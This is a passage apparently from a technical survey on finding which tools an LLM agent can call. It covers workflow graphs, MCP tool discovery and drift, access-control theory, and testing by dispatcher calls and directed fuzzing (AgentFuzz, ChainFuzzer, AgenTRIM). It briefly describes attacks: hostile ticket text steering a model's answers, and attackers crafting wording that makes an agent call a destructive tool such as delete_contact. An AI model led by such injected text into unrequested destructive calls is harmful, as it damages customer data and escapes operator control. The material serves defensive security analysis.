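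Code that the model writes can also call tools. Pydantic lets a toolset make tool calls from code, and gives code sandboxes as an example. If the model wrote the program in the sandbox, the model chose the calls, and the tools available there are reachable. If a developer wrote code that always makes the same call, the handler triggers that tool.

### Whether triggered tools belong to the agent

The case for counting triggered tools is that their effects are just as real. A leaked report harms the customers whose data it contains, whether a model or a workflow started the export. The program holds the credentials for the export either way, and a bill of materials that omitted the export would be incomplete. Small edits, such as replacing the date check with a question to the model, can also make triggered tools reachable.

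The argument against counting `export_report` as one of the agent's tools is that most questions about an agent's tools are about what the model could cause. An approval rule for `export_report` would interrupt staff every month to confirm something the developer had already decided. An evaluator who credited the model with the export would be measuring the workflow. For an analyst listing what a hostile ticket could cause, a fixed export to a fixed address would be a false positive and lower the list's precision.

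The case for leaving out tools that a workflow calls itself is stronger when listing the reachable set than when taking an inventory of the whole program, where the case for including them is stronger. A single list can serve both purposes if it records what starts each call and what supplies its arguments. A reviewer worried about hostile text can then ignore fixed exports and still check those whose address comes from the model.

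### Checking which workflow steps can run

If a framework represents a workflow as a graph, software can check which steps are reachable before anyone runs it. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a program that extracts such graphs from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK. Each node has a type, such as a model call, a tool, a *router* that chooses a branch, or a person who gives approval. A search from the entry node $v_0$ finds $\text{Reach}(v_0)$, the nodes that some path leads to. Writing $T(v)$ for the tool names on node $v$, the tools that the workflow might run are

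$$\bigcup_{v \,\in\, \text{Reach}(v_0)} T(v).$$

Only tool nodes can carry names in this graph model, so a model call's own tools appear in the result only if the extracted graph gives them a separate tool node. The result also combines triggered tools with tools the model selects, because the graph doesn't record whether a router branches on the model's answer or on something else, such as the date. For the support program, the search would correctly find that `export_report` can run, but someone would still have to read the router's code to find out whether that depends on the model's answer.

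Agentproof runs six checks on the structure of the graph. One looks for dead ends. In the paper's example, the developer of an email workflow forgot to connect a drafting step to the step that sends the message, so normal-priority emails never get sent, although a text search would find the sending tool in the code. Another check flags tool nodes that declare no tool names. An inventory should list these as unknown nodes.

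An optional check finds sensitive tools that can run without approval. It deletes every human node from the graph and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path avoids approval. The user has to list the sensitive tools by name, so the check could miss a renamed tool.

Users can also write rules about the order of events, which Agentproof checks against every path. One form of rule requires that after one event happens, another must happen before the first can happen again. The paper's rule for approving deployments has this form, with deployment as the first event and approval as the second, so it accepts approval that comes after the deployment. By the published definition, a run that deploys once and ends without approval also passes. The check that deletes human nodes enforces approval better because it requires the human step to come before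 the tool.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they had written to include typical faults. Five had structural defects, and ten had no human approval step. For two common kinds of rule, the graph search found every violation that ten random runs of each workflow had found. It also found a missing review after an email draft, on a path that none of that workflow's random runs had taken. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for workflows the size of those tested, which had 5 to 12 nodes.

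These results show that the checks work on correctly extracted graphs, but they provide little evidence about extraction from real projects. In 27 tests on simplified framework code, Agentproof recovered all nodes and edges. It misclassified some human nodes in LangGraph because it recognizes them by the word "human" in their names. A node called `manager_review` would therefore cause a false alarm. The reverse error is more dangerous, because Agentproof could mistake a model call named `humanize_reply` for human approval.

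Agentproof assumes that every branch is possible. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce false alarms but haven't measured how many. The assumption matches the definition of $R$ for branches that the model selects, so it adds no errors there. False alarms come from branches that ordinary code controls, such as a test for a setting that no customer ever turns on.

The guarantee covers only the graph that Agentproof extracted. Some frameworks let a program add agents or change transitions during a run, and Xavier and colleagues say such a program needs a new check after each change.

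## Tools discovered from MCP servers during a run

A configuration file can connect an agent to an MCP server without naming any of the server's tools. The entry for `crm` in the support program might be no longer than this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "crm": {"url": "https://crm.example.com/mcp"}
  }
}
```

The harness has to request the tool names from the server, which may return different ones tomorrow or for another user. If the server ran on the user's own machine, the entry would contain a command instead of an address, and an analyst could at least use that command to find a package with readable code. An analyst can't look up the tools in MCP's public registry, because its format has no place for tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in them.

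### What each message reveals

Model Context Protocol (2026) replaces the old handshake, in which client and server agreed on a protocol version and optional features, with a request named `server/discover`. Clients don't have to send this request, but every server must be able to answer it. The reply from `crm` would include `"tools": {"listChanged": true}`, which means that the server has tools and can announce changes to its list, but it would not include the tools' names.

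The names come from `tools/list`. Suppose `crm` sends one tool per page. The main part of its first response would look like this:

```json
{
  "tools": [{"name": "find_contact",
             "description": "Find a customer by name.",
             "inputSchema": {"type": "object"}}],
  "nextCursor": "1",
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

The `nextCursor` field means there are more tools. The client sends its value back and gets a second page, which contains `update_contact` and no `nextCursor`, marking the end of the list. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) lets the server choose the page size and treats even an empty string as a valid cursor. A Python client that loops with `while cursor:` would stop at an empty string and miss the remaining pages.

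The client opens a stream and requests notifications of changes to the tool list. When the operators of the `crm` server add a `merge_contacts` tool, the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed`. This notification contains no tool names, so the client has to request the list again. To call a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.

| Message | What it reveals about `crm` |
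|---|---|
| `server/discover` | It has tools and can announce changes |
| `tools/list`, first page | `find_contact`, with more to follow |
| `tools/list`, second page | `update_contact`, and the list ends |
| `notifications/tools/list_changed` | The list has changed |
| `tools/list` again | `merge_contacts` is new |
| `tools/call` for `delete_contact` | The tool runs, although no list included it |
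| `tools/call` for `run_sql` | The server has no such tool |

A client that correctly sends every list request finds three of the server's four tools. It can find the fourth, `delete_contact`, only by calling it, which requires knowing or guessing the name.

### What the protocol does not guarantee

The Model Context Protocol requires a server to return the tools "currently available to the requesting client". This list may depend on the client's credential, so the list a reviewer gets with a read-only token is weak evidence of which tools an administrator would have.

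The list may also be out of date. The `ttlMs` value above lets the client treat the page as fresh for five minutes, but Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this as a hint, and the server may change its tools sooner. If a later request fails, the client may keep using the expired list. By default, though, the official Python library for servers marks every list as immediately stale, according to Model Context Protocol.

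The pages may also combine into a list that was never correct. Suppose `crm` lists `find_contact`, `merge_contacts` and `update_contact` in that order, sends two per page, and uses the position in the list as the cursor. The client fetches the first page. The operators then withdraw `find_contact`, so `update_contact` moves up to second place, and the client's request for everything after second place returns nothing. The client's list now includes `find_contact`, which no longer exists, and omits `update_contact`, which was available throughout.

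The absence of a change notice is only weak evidence that a server's tools haven't changed. The specification recommends that servers send notices but doesn't require it. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) requires the client to ask for notices, allows the server to agree to only some of them, and requires a client that reconnects to a local server to ask again.

Some clients also fail to show a server's full, current tool list. A bug report on the forum for Cursor, a coding tool, says that Cursor showed only eight of a server's fourteen tools. The other six were on a second page of the list, which Cursor never requested. Another thread there reports that Cursor didn't act on change notices. These are users' reports about particular versions, but they show why an analyst who wants the server's list should request it directly from the server instead of copying it from the client's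 settings page.

Even a complete, current list doesn't limit which tools the server will run. The specification requires "proper access controls" but doesn't explicitly require servers to refuse calls to unlisted tools, and the Kubernetes server described earlier accepted such calls.

As of July 2026, a server's tool list must no longer vary between connections or change as a side effect of another request. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server that lists only `connect_database` at first and adds `query` and `list_tables` after the model calls it. Under the new rule, the server has to list all three from the start and reject any query that lacks a valid connection identifier.

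This makes lists much easier to analyze, because the analyst no longer has to try sequences of calls to see which tools each one reveals. Under the old rule, the list could also depend on the client. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so a tool revealed by one call might have been gone by the next. Servers that depend on sessions can keep using the older protocol until their developers update them, so an analyst should check which version a server uses before relying on the new rule.

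### How often servers change

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) give the best measurements of how tool lists change. They sampled releases of MCP server packages from January 2025 to September 2026, installed each one and requested its tools. 604 releases of 39 packages responded. Across 565 pairs of successive releases, 907 tools were new and 1,197 existing tools had a different input schema.

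The official reference servers changed much less than popular third-party ones. They had 87 schema changes in 337 pairs, or about 0.3 per pair, while the third-party servers had 1,110 in 228 pairs, or about 4.9. These counts overstate the number of separate decisions, since one mobile-automation server added two arguments to each of 37 tools. Ameur and colleagues don't claim to estimate a rate for all MCP servers, but their sample shows that a tool list copied from a popular third-party server is likely to be wrong in some detail after an update.

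*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) uses the version histories of 515 MCP servers to test how agents cope when the servers' tools change. The changes it classifies include adding, removing and replacing tools, and rewriting their descriptions.

Remote servers are harder to study because their operators can change them without publishing a release. Kraishan compared registry entries for 8,900 servers with more than one version and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address. In 370 cases (4.2%), the same registry name later pointed to a different host. A client could then request tools from a machine that nobody had reviewed. These figures describe registry entries, though, and a server can change its tools without changing its entry. Bharti (2026) followed the registry for 89 days and says in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* that nobody has yet measured how fast live tools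 change.

Published tools have also become more general. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein distinguishes *narrow-purpose* tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from *general-purpose* tools, such as one that controls a web browser or runs arbitrary code. Over the period, the share of use involving tools that modify something outside the model, rather than read or analyze data, grew from 27% to 65%. Stein attributes this growth to general-purpose tools that let agents operate a computer or browser.

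Stein measured use by downloads, with data for 3,854 servers and their 42,498 tools, so the study doesn't show how often agents called those tools. Still, the trend limits how useful any list of tool names can be. If an agent's only tool controls a browser, a list with that one entry is complete but rules out very little of what the agent can do.

### Deferred definitions and run-time activation

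If the harness uses deferred loading, the set of tools offered to a model can also grow even when no server changes. With Anthropic's API, the developer sends all the definitions but marks some with `defer_loading`, and the model sees a marked definition only after a search returns it.

Docker's *Tool Configuration* documents deferred loading in the company's own harness. If a developer defers a whole toolset, the model receives `search_tool`, which finds tools by keyword, and `add_tool`, which activates one by name. The search tolerates missing letters, so "crfil" finds `create_file`. As with other deferred tools, everything the search can return belongs in $R$ from the start. This set is finite and known in advance if the harness already has all the definitions, but it is only as certain as the server's list if they come from a live MCP server.

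An agent may also be able to activate more of a server's tools during a run. Zscaler, a security company, has an MCP server for managing its products, and its documentation lists 387 tools in 53 toolsets. (The introduction to the same page gives the number as "280+", so the documentation is worth checking against the server.) An operator can start the server with only two toolsets, containing about fifteen tools, to save space in the model's context. But the server always loads `zscaler_enable_toolset`, which lets the agent activate other toolsets. A reviewer who treated the start-up selection as a limit could therefore miss hundreds of tools.

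The server's filters are a better guide. A tool that the operator has disabled by name stays disabled even if its toolset is active, and tools that create, update or delete things are off by default. Another filter removes toolsets for products that the server's credential doesn't cover, but if Zscaler's identity service doesn't respond at start-up, the server skips that filter and starts anyway. A network failure can therefore add tools to $R$, although Zscaler's API would still reject the calls. For a given release, an analyst can list all the possible tools in advance. The current MCP rules no longer permit a call to change the list in this way, so an updated server would need to list all permitted tools at once or leave the switching to the harness.

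Docker's `mcp_catalog` tool lets an agent find and activate remote servers from Docker's catalogue. An analyst can copy the server names from the catalogue on any given day, but the set of tools is less certain because each server can change its own list and Docker can add servers. New servers can also interfere with existing tools. If two toolsets in Docker's harness contain a tool with the same name, the harness runs the handler from whichever toolset comes first.

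If an agent can connect to any address, or write and start its own server, there is no finite list to copy. Agents already help write many servers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

| Source of growth | Finite set known in advance? |
|---|---|
| A server changes its list | No, unless something outside the server restricts it |
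| The harness defers definitions it already has | Yes |
| The agent activates toolsets on a fixed release of a server | Yes, if the release's catalogue is complete |
| The agent activates servers from a catalogue | The servers on a given date, but not all their future tools |
| The agent connects to any server | No |

### Ways to bound the set

The first precaution is to *pin* the server, which means running one fixed version instead of whichever is newest, so that an update can't add tools unnoticed. Docker's harness can install missing server programs automatically, and it installs the latest version unless the developer specifies one. Even with a pinned server, the tool list can still change if the code registers tools while running, which Model Context Protocol describes as normal for servers. The analyst then has to bound the set of tools the code could register, as with any other toolset.

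Pinning is much weaker for a remote server, because the client can record the version the operator reports but can't make the operator keep running the same code. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools began behaving differently, but every server's recorded version stayed the same.

A client can also store a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of each tool's definition and ask the user again when it changes. This also catches new tools, since they have no stored hash. It doesn't find `delete_contact`, because the server never sends that tool's definition. It also misses changes to the handler. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of DBHub, a database server. Version 0.22.2 let a call change the database even in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. Comparing definitions can't reveal this change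 if the schema is the same.

Hashing also creates work for users. For the releases that Ameur and colleagues examined, hashing whole definitions would have led to 2,004 requests to reapprove existing tools, plus 907 to approve new ones, or about five per update. People who get that many requests may well stop reading them. Hashing only the input schemas would have reduced the 2,004 to 1,197. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only if the new schema allows a value that the old one didn't, such as an extra argument that selects the program in which a command runs. This would have reduced the number to 645, but it would still miss changes that leave the schema the same. None of the eight clients and scanners they surveyed appeared to ask again when a schema became more permissive, though they couldn't determine what two of them did.

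The strongest way to limit which names an agent can call is an allowlist that the client enforces at call time. Like the allowlists in OpenAI's SDK, it works even if nobody knows which tools the server has. Suppose the support program's client allows only `find_contact` and `update_contact` and refuses every other name before contacting `crm`. This removes `delete_contact` and `merge_contacts` from $R$, which falls from eight tools to six when supervisors are in scope. Filtering the list alone would not remove them. The allowlist restricts only names, so the operators could still replace the handler for `update_contact` with one that deletes contacts.

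If nothing enforces an allowlist, the inventory should keep its unknown node for `crm`, even after a `tools/list` request succeeds. The analyst can add the date, the credential used and the tool names returned to make the entry more useful without suggesting that it is complete.

### Agents that can add servers

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked a similar question about access rights, namely whether someone who lacks a right could ever obtain it. Their model is a table, the *access matrix*, with a row for each *subject* (a user or program) and a column for each *object* (such as a file). Each cell contains the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For an agent platform, one command might be:

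```
command share(agent, server, database):
    if   "connect" in [agent, server]
    and  "delete"  in [agent, database]
    then enter "delete" into [server, database]
```

This command lets an agent pass its right to delete records to a connected server. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't already contain it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that whether a right can leak is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every set of commands, starting table and right.

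The proof turns a computer program into a set of commands. The table stores the program's memory, with one subject for each memory cell and rights that stand for the symbols in it. Each command carries out one step of the program, and creating a subject adds memory. The right leaks exactly when the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

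The same paper shows that the problem becomes decidable if commands can't create subjects or objects. With $m$ subjects, $n$ objects and $k$ kinds of right, there are then at most $2^{kmn}$ possible tables, so a search through every table the commands can produce always ends, though it may take far too long in practice. The problem is also decidable if each command makes only one change.

The *take-grant model*, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder published the same year, allows creation but fixes the rules. It represents rights as arrows in a graph. A subject with the *take* right over another subject can copy the other's rights, and a subject with the *grant* right over another can give it rights of its own. Subjects can also create new nodes and give up rights. Under these rules, whether a subject can ever obtain a right over an object can be decided in time proportional to the size of the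 graph. In the simplest case, where every node is a subject and all subjects cooperate, subject $x$ can obtain a right over $y$ if and only if $x$ already has that right or is connected to a subject that has it by a chain of take and grant arrows, each pointing in either direction.

Suppose Triage could add servers and pass its `crm` token to them. In the take-grant model, Triage would have a grant arrow to each new server, so any of them could obtain Triage's access to customer records. If the harness instead kept the token from the LLM and sent it only to `crm`, new servers could not get access this way. An analyst would still have to include in the starting graph any rights that a new server already held, because the take-grant creation rule covers only new nodes that begin without rights. The simple version of the take-grant model also tracks rights but not copied information, so it would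 not show that Triage could look up a customer's address and send it to another server as an argument.

The 1976 result means that no checker can handle every possible set of rules for creating servers and passing on rights. Designers of agent platforms can either restrict the rules, as the take-grant model does, or use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". Agents that can add servers can still be analyzed when the catalogue is finite, as it is for Zscaler's server and would be for a harness that could activate only servers on a fixed list and enforced an allowlist for each. An analyst can always give a safe upper limit by assuming that every doubtful transfer of rights is possible.

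The difficulty with `crm` is different because its operators could add a tool tomorrow that nobody has written yet. An analyst couldn't predict that tool from today's code even if the leakage problem were decidable.

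## Running the agent to find its tools

Running the support program can show what its source code doesn't, such as which tools `crm` lists for a particular credential. A tester can read the requests the harness sends, record the calls it executes, or check how its dispatcher responds to a name. These methods measure different things. The table shows how many of the eight tools in $R$ each of five such methods finds when a supervisor is logged in and the server's operators have not yet added `merge_contacts`.

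| Method | What it measures | Tools found |
|---|---|---|
| Read the first request to each agent | Offered | 6 |
| Log the calls in one session | Exercised | 2 |
| Ask Triage's model what it can do | Offered, at best | up to 4 |
| Send all known names to each agent's dispatcher | Callable | 7 |
| Search for inputs that lead to a given tool | Exercised | depends on the search |

### Building the agent with a stand-in model

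A *stand-in model* is ordinary code that replaces the LLM and returns scripted output. The harness still assembles toolsets, applies filters and builds requests, so a tester can read the resulting tool list without paying for a model or depending on its choices. Pydantic supplies one called `TestModel`, which by default calls all the agent's tools and then returns an answer. The tester can print the tools from the last request.

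That printout covers only the last step of the last run, so a tester should save every request if the tools can change. It can also list tools the model hasn't seen, because Pydantic keeps deferred tools among the request's function tools and records separately which ones are visible. A second list contains only the tools in the provider's ordinary tools field, so it may omit a tool that was added during a run and reached the model another way.

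`TestModel` also runs the real handlers. If a tester pointed it at the live support program, it could issue a refund and change a customer's record. Pydantic's *Testing* recommends a setting that blocks requests to real models, but that setting doesn't stop tools from running. The tester can replace the handlers with harmless ones or set `TestModel` to call no tools. If it calls none, no handler can register more tools or switch toolsets, so the tester sees only the starting list.

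The scripted arguments can also leave parts of a tool's code unrun. In Pydantic's weather example, `TestModel` always supplies a date in the past, so the tool looks up historical weather and never runs its forecasting branch. If that branch registered a new tool, the test would not reveal it.

Deep Agents Code, LangChain's coding agent for the terminal, has a command that lists its tools, `dcode tools list`. The command builds the agent with a placeholder model that needs no network or credentials, then reads the part of the compiled graph that runs tools. The output is closer to a list of callable tools than a list of tools offered to the model. If other code hid a tool from the model but left its handler in the graph, the command would still list it.

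LangGraph has no public function for listing an agent's tools, so LangChain's code reads an internal field. The code returns `None` if it can't inspect the graph and an empty list if the agent has no tools, so a failed inspection doesn't make an agent look harmless. The command requests MCP tools separately and reports servers that failed to load, need a login or are switched off. A tester can treat each of those servers as an unknown node.

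The list of tools can be wrong if the test uses different settings from the installation. In LangChain's *collect_built_in_tools*, the list includes `web_search` only if the developer has configured the search service Tavily, and `js_eval`, which runs JavaScript, only if the caller turns on an option that is off by default. A tester who kept the defaults would therefore miss `js_eval` even if the installation had the interpreter turned on.

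### Logging requests and calls

A log of model requests shows which tools the harness offered at each step, and a log of executed calls shows which tools the program used. To record calls, a developer can use a wrapper from Pydantic's documentation that logs each call before it starts and again when it finishes or fails. The wrapper records only calls that pass through the toolset it wraps. In the support program, a wrapper around Triage's tools would miss calls by Refunds, the monthly export, any request the dispatcher refused before it reached the toolset, and web searches that the model provider runs on its own servers.

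OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what programs do. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a field for the tool definitions available to a model, but the field is opt-in. A default trace may therefore show which tool the model requested without showing the others it could have chosen.

Some agents list their tools when a session starts. According to the documentation of ClaudeCode, a third-party library for running Anthropic's Claude Code from other programs, the first message of a session lists the available tools and MCP servers. That list won't include tools that a server adds later.

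### Asking the agent

The quickest method is to ask the agent what it can do. Its answer is often roughly right, because the request to the model contains the definitions of the offered tools. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) took agents' own lists of their tools and kept the entries that could be confirmed by running the agents. The resulting lists had a precision of 0.965 and a recall of 0.938. The test agents were small, with tools drawn from a pool of twenty.

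But a model can't inspect the dispatcher. Triage's model can't report `delete_contact` because it never receives that tool's definition, and it can report Refunds' tools only if the handoff description mentions them. A developer's instructions may require the model to keep some tools confidential, hostile text in a ticket may instruct it to give a false answer, or it may simply make a mistake.

Models are particularly unreliable at noticing that a tool is missing. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly went ahead with 29% of the impossible tasks in a benchmark of function calls and 99% of those in a benchmark that simulates customer service for shops and airlines. Dividing the work between a planning agent and an executing agent reduced the average rate of these errors from 54.6% to 17.5%. Since the error rate depends so heavily on the setting,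 a model's statement that it can issue refunds is at most a reason to check whether it has a tool for doing so.

### Sending names to the dispatcher

A more direct test bypasses the LLM. The tester writes a tool call in the format the model would use and checks whether the handler starts. Pydantic's `FunctionModel` makes this easy, because the tester supplies the function that produces the model's output:

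```python
def request_tool(messages, info):
    if len(messages) == 1:
        call = ToolCallPart("delete_contact", {"id": "test-1"})
        return ModelResponse(parts=[call])
    return ModelResponse(parts=[TextPart("done")])

with triage.override(model=FunctionModel(request_tool)):
    triage.run_sync("Dispatcher test")
```

Running the agent tests whether a tool is callable in one state. For the support program, a tester might try all ten names with both agents, once as an ordinary staff member and once as a supervisor, which takes 40 calls. With a supervisor logged in, five tools run from Triage and two from Refunds, and the other three names fail.

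The tests should run in a sandbox with a copy of the customer database, because a successful call to `delete_contact` deletes a contact. They also need valid arguments. A harness may reject a call with a missing field before the handler starts, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the harness won't run the tool at all. The safest way to check whether a local tool ran is to add a line at the top of its handler that logs when it starts. If the tool runs on a remote server, the tester may have to check whether the test record was deleted.

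A program can contain another dispatcher outside the harness. In Pydantic's example of tools that run in a web page, the page itself looks up each requested name and returns "Unknown tool" if it has no matching function. A test that stops when the agent's run ends would not reach that lookup.

The dispatcher may also accept calls from a stand-in model that the real model couldn't make, because `FunctionModel` isn't subject to a provider's constrained decoding. If the provider constrains decoding, the tester should note that next to the result.

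The main weakness is that a tester has to know which names to try. The tester would have to find `delete_contact` in the server's code or documentation, or guess it from `update_contact`. Otherwise, the tester would find six tools instead of seven. A failed call rules out only that name, for that agent and user, at that point in a run.

### Searching for inputs that lead to a tool

Dispatcher tests don't show whether a real model can be led to make the call. *Directed fuzzing* looks for an input that makes a program reach a chosen piece of code. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) applies it to agents with a program called AgentFuzz. AgentFuzz first searches the agent's source code for sensitive operations, such as running code or querying a database, and traces function calls back from them. An LLM then writes requests based on the names of the classes and functions on those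 call paths. AgentFuzz sends the requests to the agent, measures how close each run came to the target operation, and revises the most promising requests. It may change what a request asks for so that the model picks a different tool, or change the data in it so that the arguments pass a check in the code.

AgentFuzz found 828 such places in 20 open-source agents and spent up to five minutes on each place. It reported 34 vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed all of them. LLMSmith, a static analyzer, produced 342 reports for the same agents, of which ten were correct. Nine of the 25 vulnerabilities it missed involved indirect calls, like the ones frameworks use to run tools. The other sixteen involved operations that weren't on its list.

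Liu and colleagues give AgentFuzz's recall as 97%, but they measured it against 35 vulnerabilities, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself. Their manual check of 83 randomly chosen places that AgentFuzz had judged safe is a better guide to its recall. They found one vulnerability, which AgentFuzz had missed because the agent stored the input and used it only in a second interaction. If the same proportion held for all the places it judged safe, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities and its recall would be about 78%. One miss is too few for a good estimate, and the true number of missed vulnerabilities could plausibly be anywhere from one to about fifty.

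Most of the other places were safe because a user's text couldn't influence the operation, but the tool containing it may still be reachable. For example, AgentFuzz would rightly report nothing for a tool that runs one fixed query, even if a model can call it.

An agent may have to call other tools before it can reach a particular one. ChainFuzzer, a program by Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), looks for sequences in which one tool's output becomes another's input, directly or through something like a saved file. It works backward from tools that perform sensitive operations. For each sequence, it writes a request, runs the agent on it, compares the recorded calls with the intended ones and revises the request if they differ. It accepts a request only if the agent completes the sequence five times in a row.

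Wu and colleagues used ChainFuzzer to test 20 agents with a total of 998 tools. It identified 2,388 candidate sequences and found reliable requests for 2,213 of them. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. The tests took 68 hours and 236,000 tool calls.

In their sample of 200 sequences, agents completed the intended sequence in 27% of runs with the first version of each request and in 95% with the revised version. The tools and the code were the same in both cases, so a tester who tried only the first requests would have seen most runs fail for reasons unrelated to which tools the agent could call. Wu and colleagues list missing preconditions, wrongly filled arguments and detours in the model's plan among the causes.

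It isn't clear how many of the 175 sequences without a reliable request were impossible and how many needed a better request. Results also depend on the test environment. A sequence that works in the deployed product may fail in a sandbox that blocks network access or lacks a required credential.

### The arithmetic of absence

Suppose an agent calls a certain tool in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that the tool appears at least once in $n$ runs is

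$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, a thousand runs will include at least one call with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. There is therefore a 37% chance that the tool never appears. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

runs. As a rule of thumb, if a tool hasn't appeared in $n$ runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 runs without a call to `delete_contact`, the rate could still be nearly 0.1%. In a program that handles 10,000 conversations a day, that would be up to ten deletions daily.

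Finding every rare tool takes more runs than finding one. If ten tools each appeared in 0.1% of runs, independently of each other, 3,000 runs would reveal all ten only about 60% of the time.

A tester usually doesn't know the rates. *STADS* (2018) describes how to estimate what testing has yet to reveal with the *Good-Turing estimator*, which is also used in ecology and other fields. It divides the number of things seen exactly once by the number of samples. If two tools each appeared in just one of 1,000 runs, the estimate is 2/1,000, or an average of 0.002 new tools in the next run. Since one run can call several new tools, the estimated chance of seeing at least one is at most 0.2%. The paper applies the estimator to fuzzing, where it helps testers decide when to stop.

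All of this assumes that future runs resemble the tested ones, but an attacker chooses requests deliberately. An attacker who finds wording that makes the model call `delete_contact` can send it every time, and the rate for those runs may be close to 100% however rare the call was in testing. The revised requests in Wu and colleagues' experiment showed that the rate depends on the inputs as well as the agent, so a low value of $p$ in testing doesn't limit how often an attacker can trigger the call.

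The calculation can also fail without an attacker. If no supervisor takes part in the tests, the program will never run `issue_refund`, however many runs there are. Repeating the same prompts also adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Suppose only one kind of request leads to a certain tool, and that kind makes up 0.1% of real traffic. A tester who draws 30 real requests and runs each a hundred times has 3,000 runs, but only about a 3% chance of having included that kind of request.

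### Combining static and dynamic results

Running the agent finds tools that static analysis couldn't resolve, but it misses tools that no test used, which static analysis can still find. The best starting estimate is therefore the union $S \cup D$, where $S$ is the static list and $D$ is the set of tools that tests showed the agent could call. For the support program, the static graph and the server's start-up list together contain six tools. Dispatcher tests add `delete_contact`, which raises recall from 0.75 to 0.88, but the unknown node for `crm` stays in the graph.

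Keeping only the tools that appear in both sets would be a serious mistake. If $D$ were the log of a single session, this rule would cut the six tools to two and drop `send_email` only because nobody sent an email that day.

Traces can also confirm individual links. If an analyzer such as AGENTFLOW reports that Refunds can call `send_email`, a trace confirms this for that version and configuration if it shows the model behind Refunds requesting the tool and the handler starting. Before adding anything to $D$, the tester has to exclude calls that a workflow or a unit test made, or $D$ will wrongly include `export_report`.

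Disagreements show where to look next.

| Disagreement | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| In the code analysis but never in a run | Nobody tested the right state, or the link is false | Call it by name in each relevant state |
| In a run but not in the code analysis | Run-time registration, a changed server, or a workflow call | Find what started the call and where the handler came from |
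| Offered but refused | A permission check or an expired list | Repeat with other users and a fresh list |

A tester should remove a tool from the combined list only after finding a reason in the code or configuration, such as a check that always refuses the call, and not just because no trace shows a call to it.

### AgenTRIM

AgenTRIM, by Betser and colleagues at Fujitsu, automates much of this combination. It first reads the agent's source code for signs of tools, including decorators, tool classes and tables that match names to handlers. It also follows references in the MCP configuration to Python files. If the code isn't available, it starts from the agent's own description of its tools.

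AgenTRIM then tests each candidate tool by having an LLM write a request that names it, running the agent on that request, and checking the recorded trace for the tools the agent called. It keeps the tools it can confirm and rewrites their descriptions to match what they did. Finally, an LLM suggests further tools that such an agent might have, and AgenTRIM tests those in the same way. A separate component uses the finished list to restrict which tools the agent can use while the agent works.

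Betser and colleagues built 500 test agents in three frameworks, giving each a random selection from a pool of 20 tools. On these agents, AgenTRIM had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.997. It also found every tool, with no false entries, in six agents from other projects. To see which steps mattered, they varied the source of the initial tool list and the method of checking it.

| Source of the first list | Check | Precision | Recall |
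|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | 0.357 | 0.895 |
| Code | An LLM's judgment | 0.627 | 0.816 |
| Code | Traces | 1.0 | 0.997 |
| The agent's own account | An LLM's judgment | 0.89 | 0.922 |
| The agent's own account | Traces | 0.965 | 0.938 |
| None | Traces | 0.76 | 0.152 |

Checking candidates against traces removed all the false entries from the code analysis, whereas an LLM's judgment left many in place and discarded some real tools. Recall also rose from 0.895 to 0.997, which the check as defined in the paper can't explain, because it only removes candidates. The traces probably also revealed tools that an agent called while AgenTRIM was testing for something else, or corrected names that the code analysis had got wrong.

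Another experiment is more informative about real deployments, where the code may not mention every tool. Betser and colleagues gave agents all 20 tools but removed some from AgenTRIM's list after the code analysis. With five removed, the step that suggests further tools raised recall from 0.75 to 0.80 by finding about 22% of the missing tools. With fifteen removed, it found 14%. AgenTRIM was much better at confirming tools whose names it was given. When it had all 20 names to check, recall was between 0.94 and 0.98, however many tools had been removed.

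AgenTRIM's perfect precision is also unsurprising, because a tool that appears in a trace of the agent's calls almost certainly exists. The risk is that AgenTRIM discards a tool the agent can call, which may happen if the model refuses a request or can't meet the tool's preconditions. Recall also depends on the model that AgenTRIM itself uses. In a smaller test with 30 agents, recall was 0.99 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with Command A, even though the agents could reach the same tools in both cases.

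The published tests don't cover several situations that matter for the support program, such as permissions that differ between users or a server that runs tools it doesn't list. AgenTRIM also needs an isolated environment, because it confirms a tool by getting the agent to use it, and one of the tools in Betser and colleagues' pool deletes Gmail messages.

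## From the names of tools to what they can do

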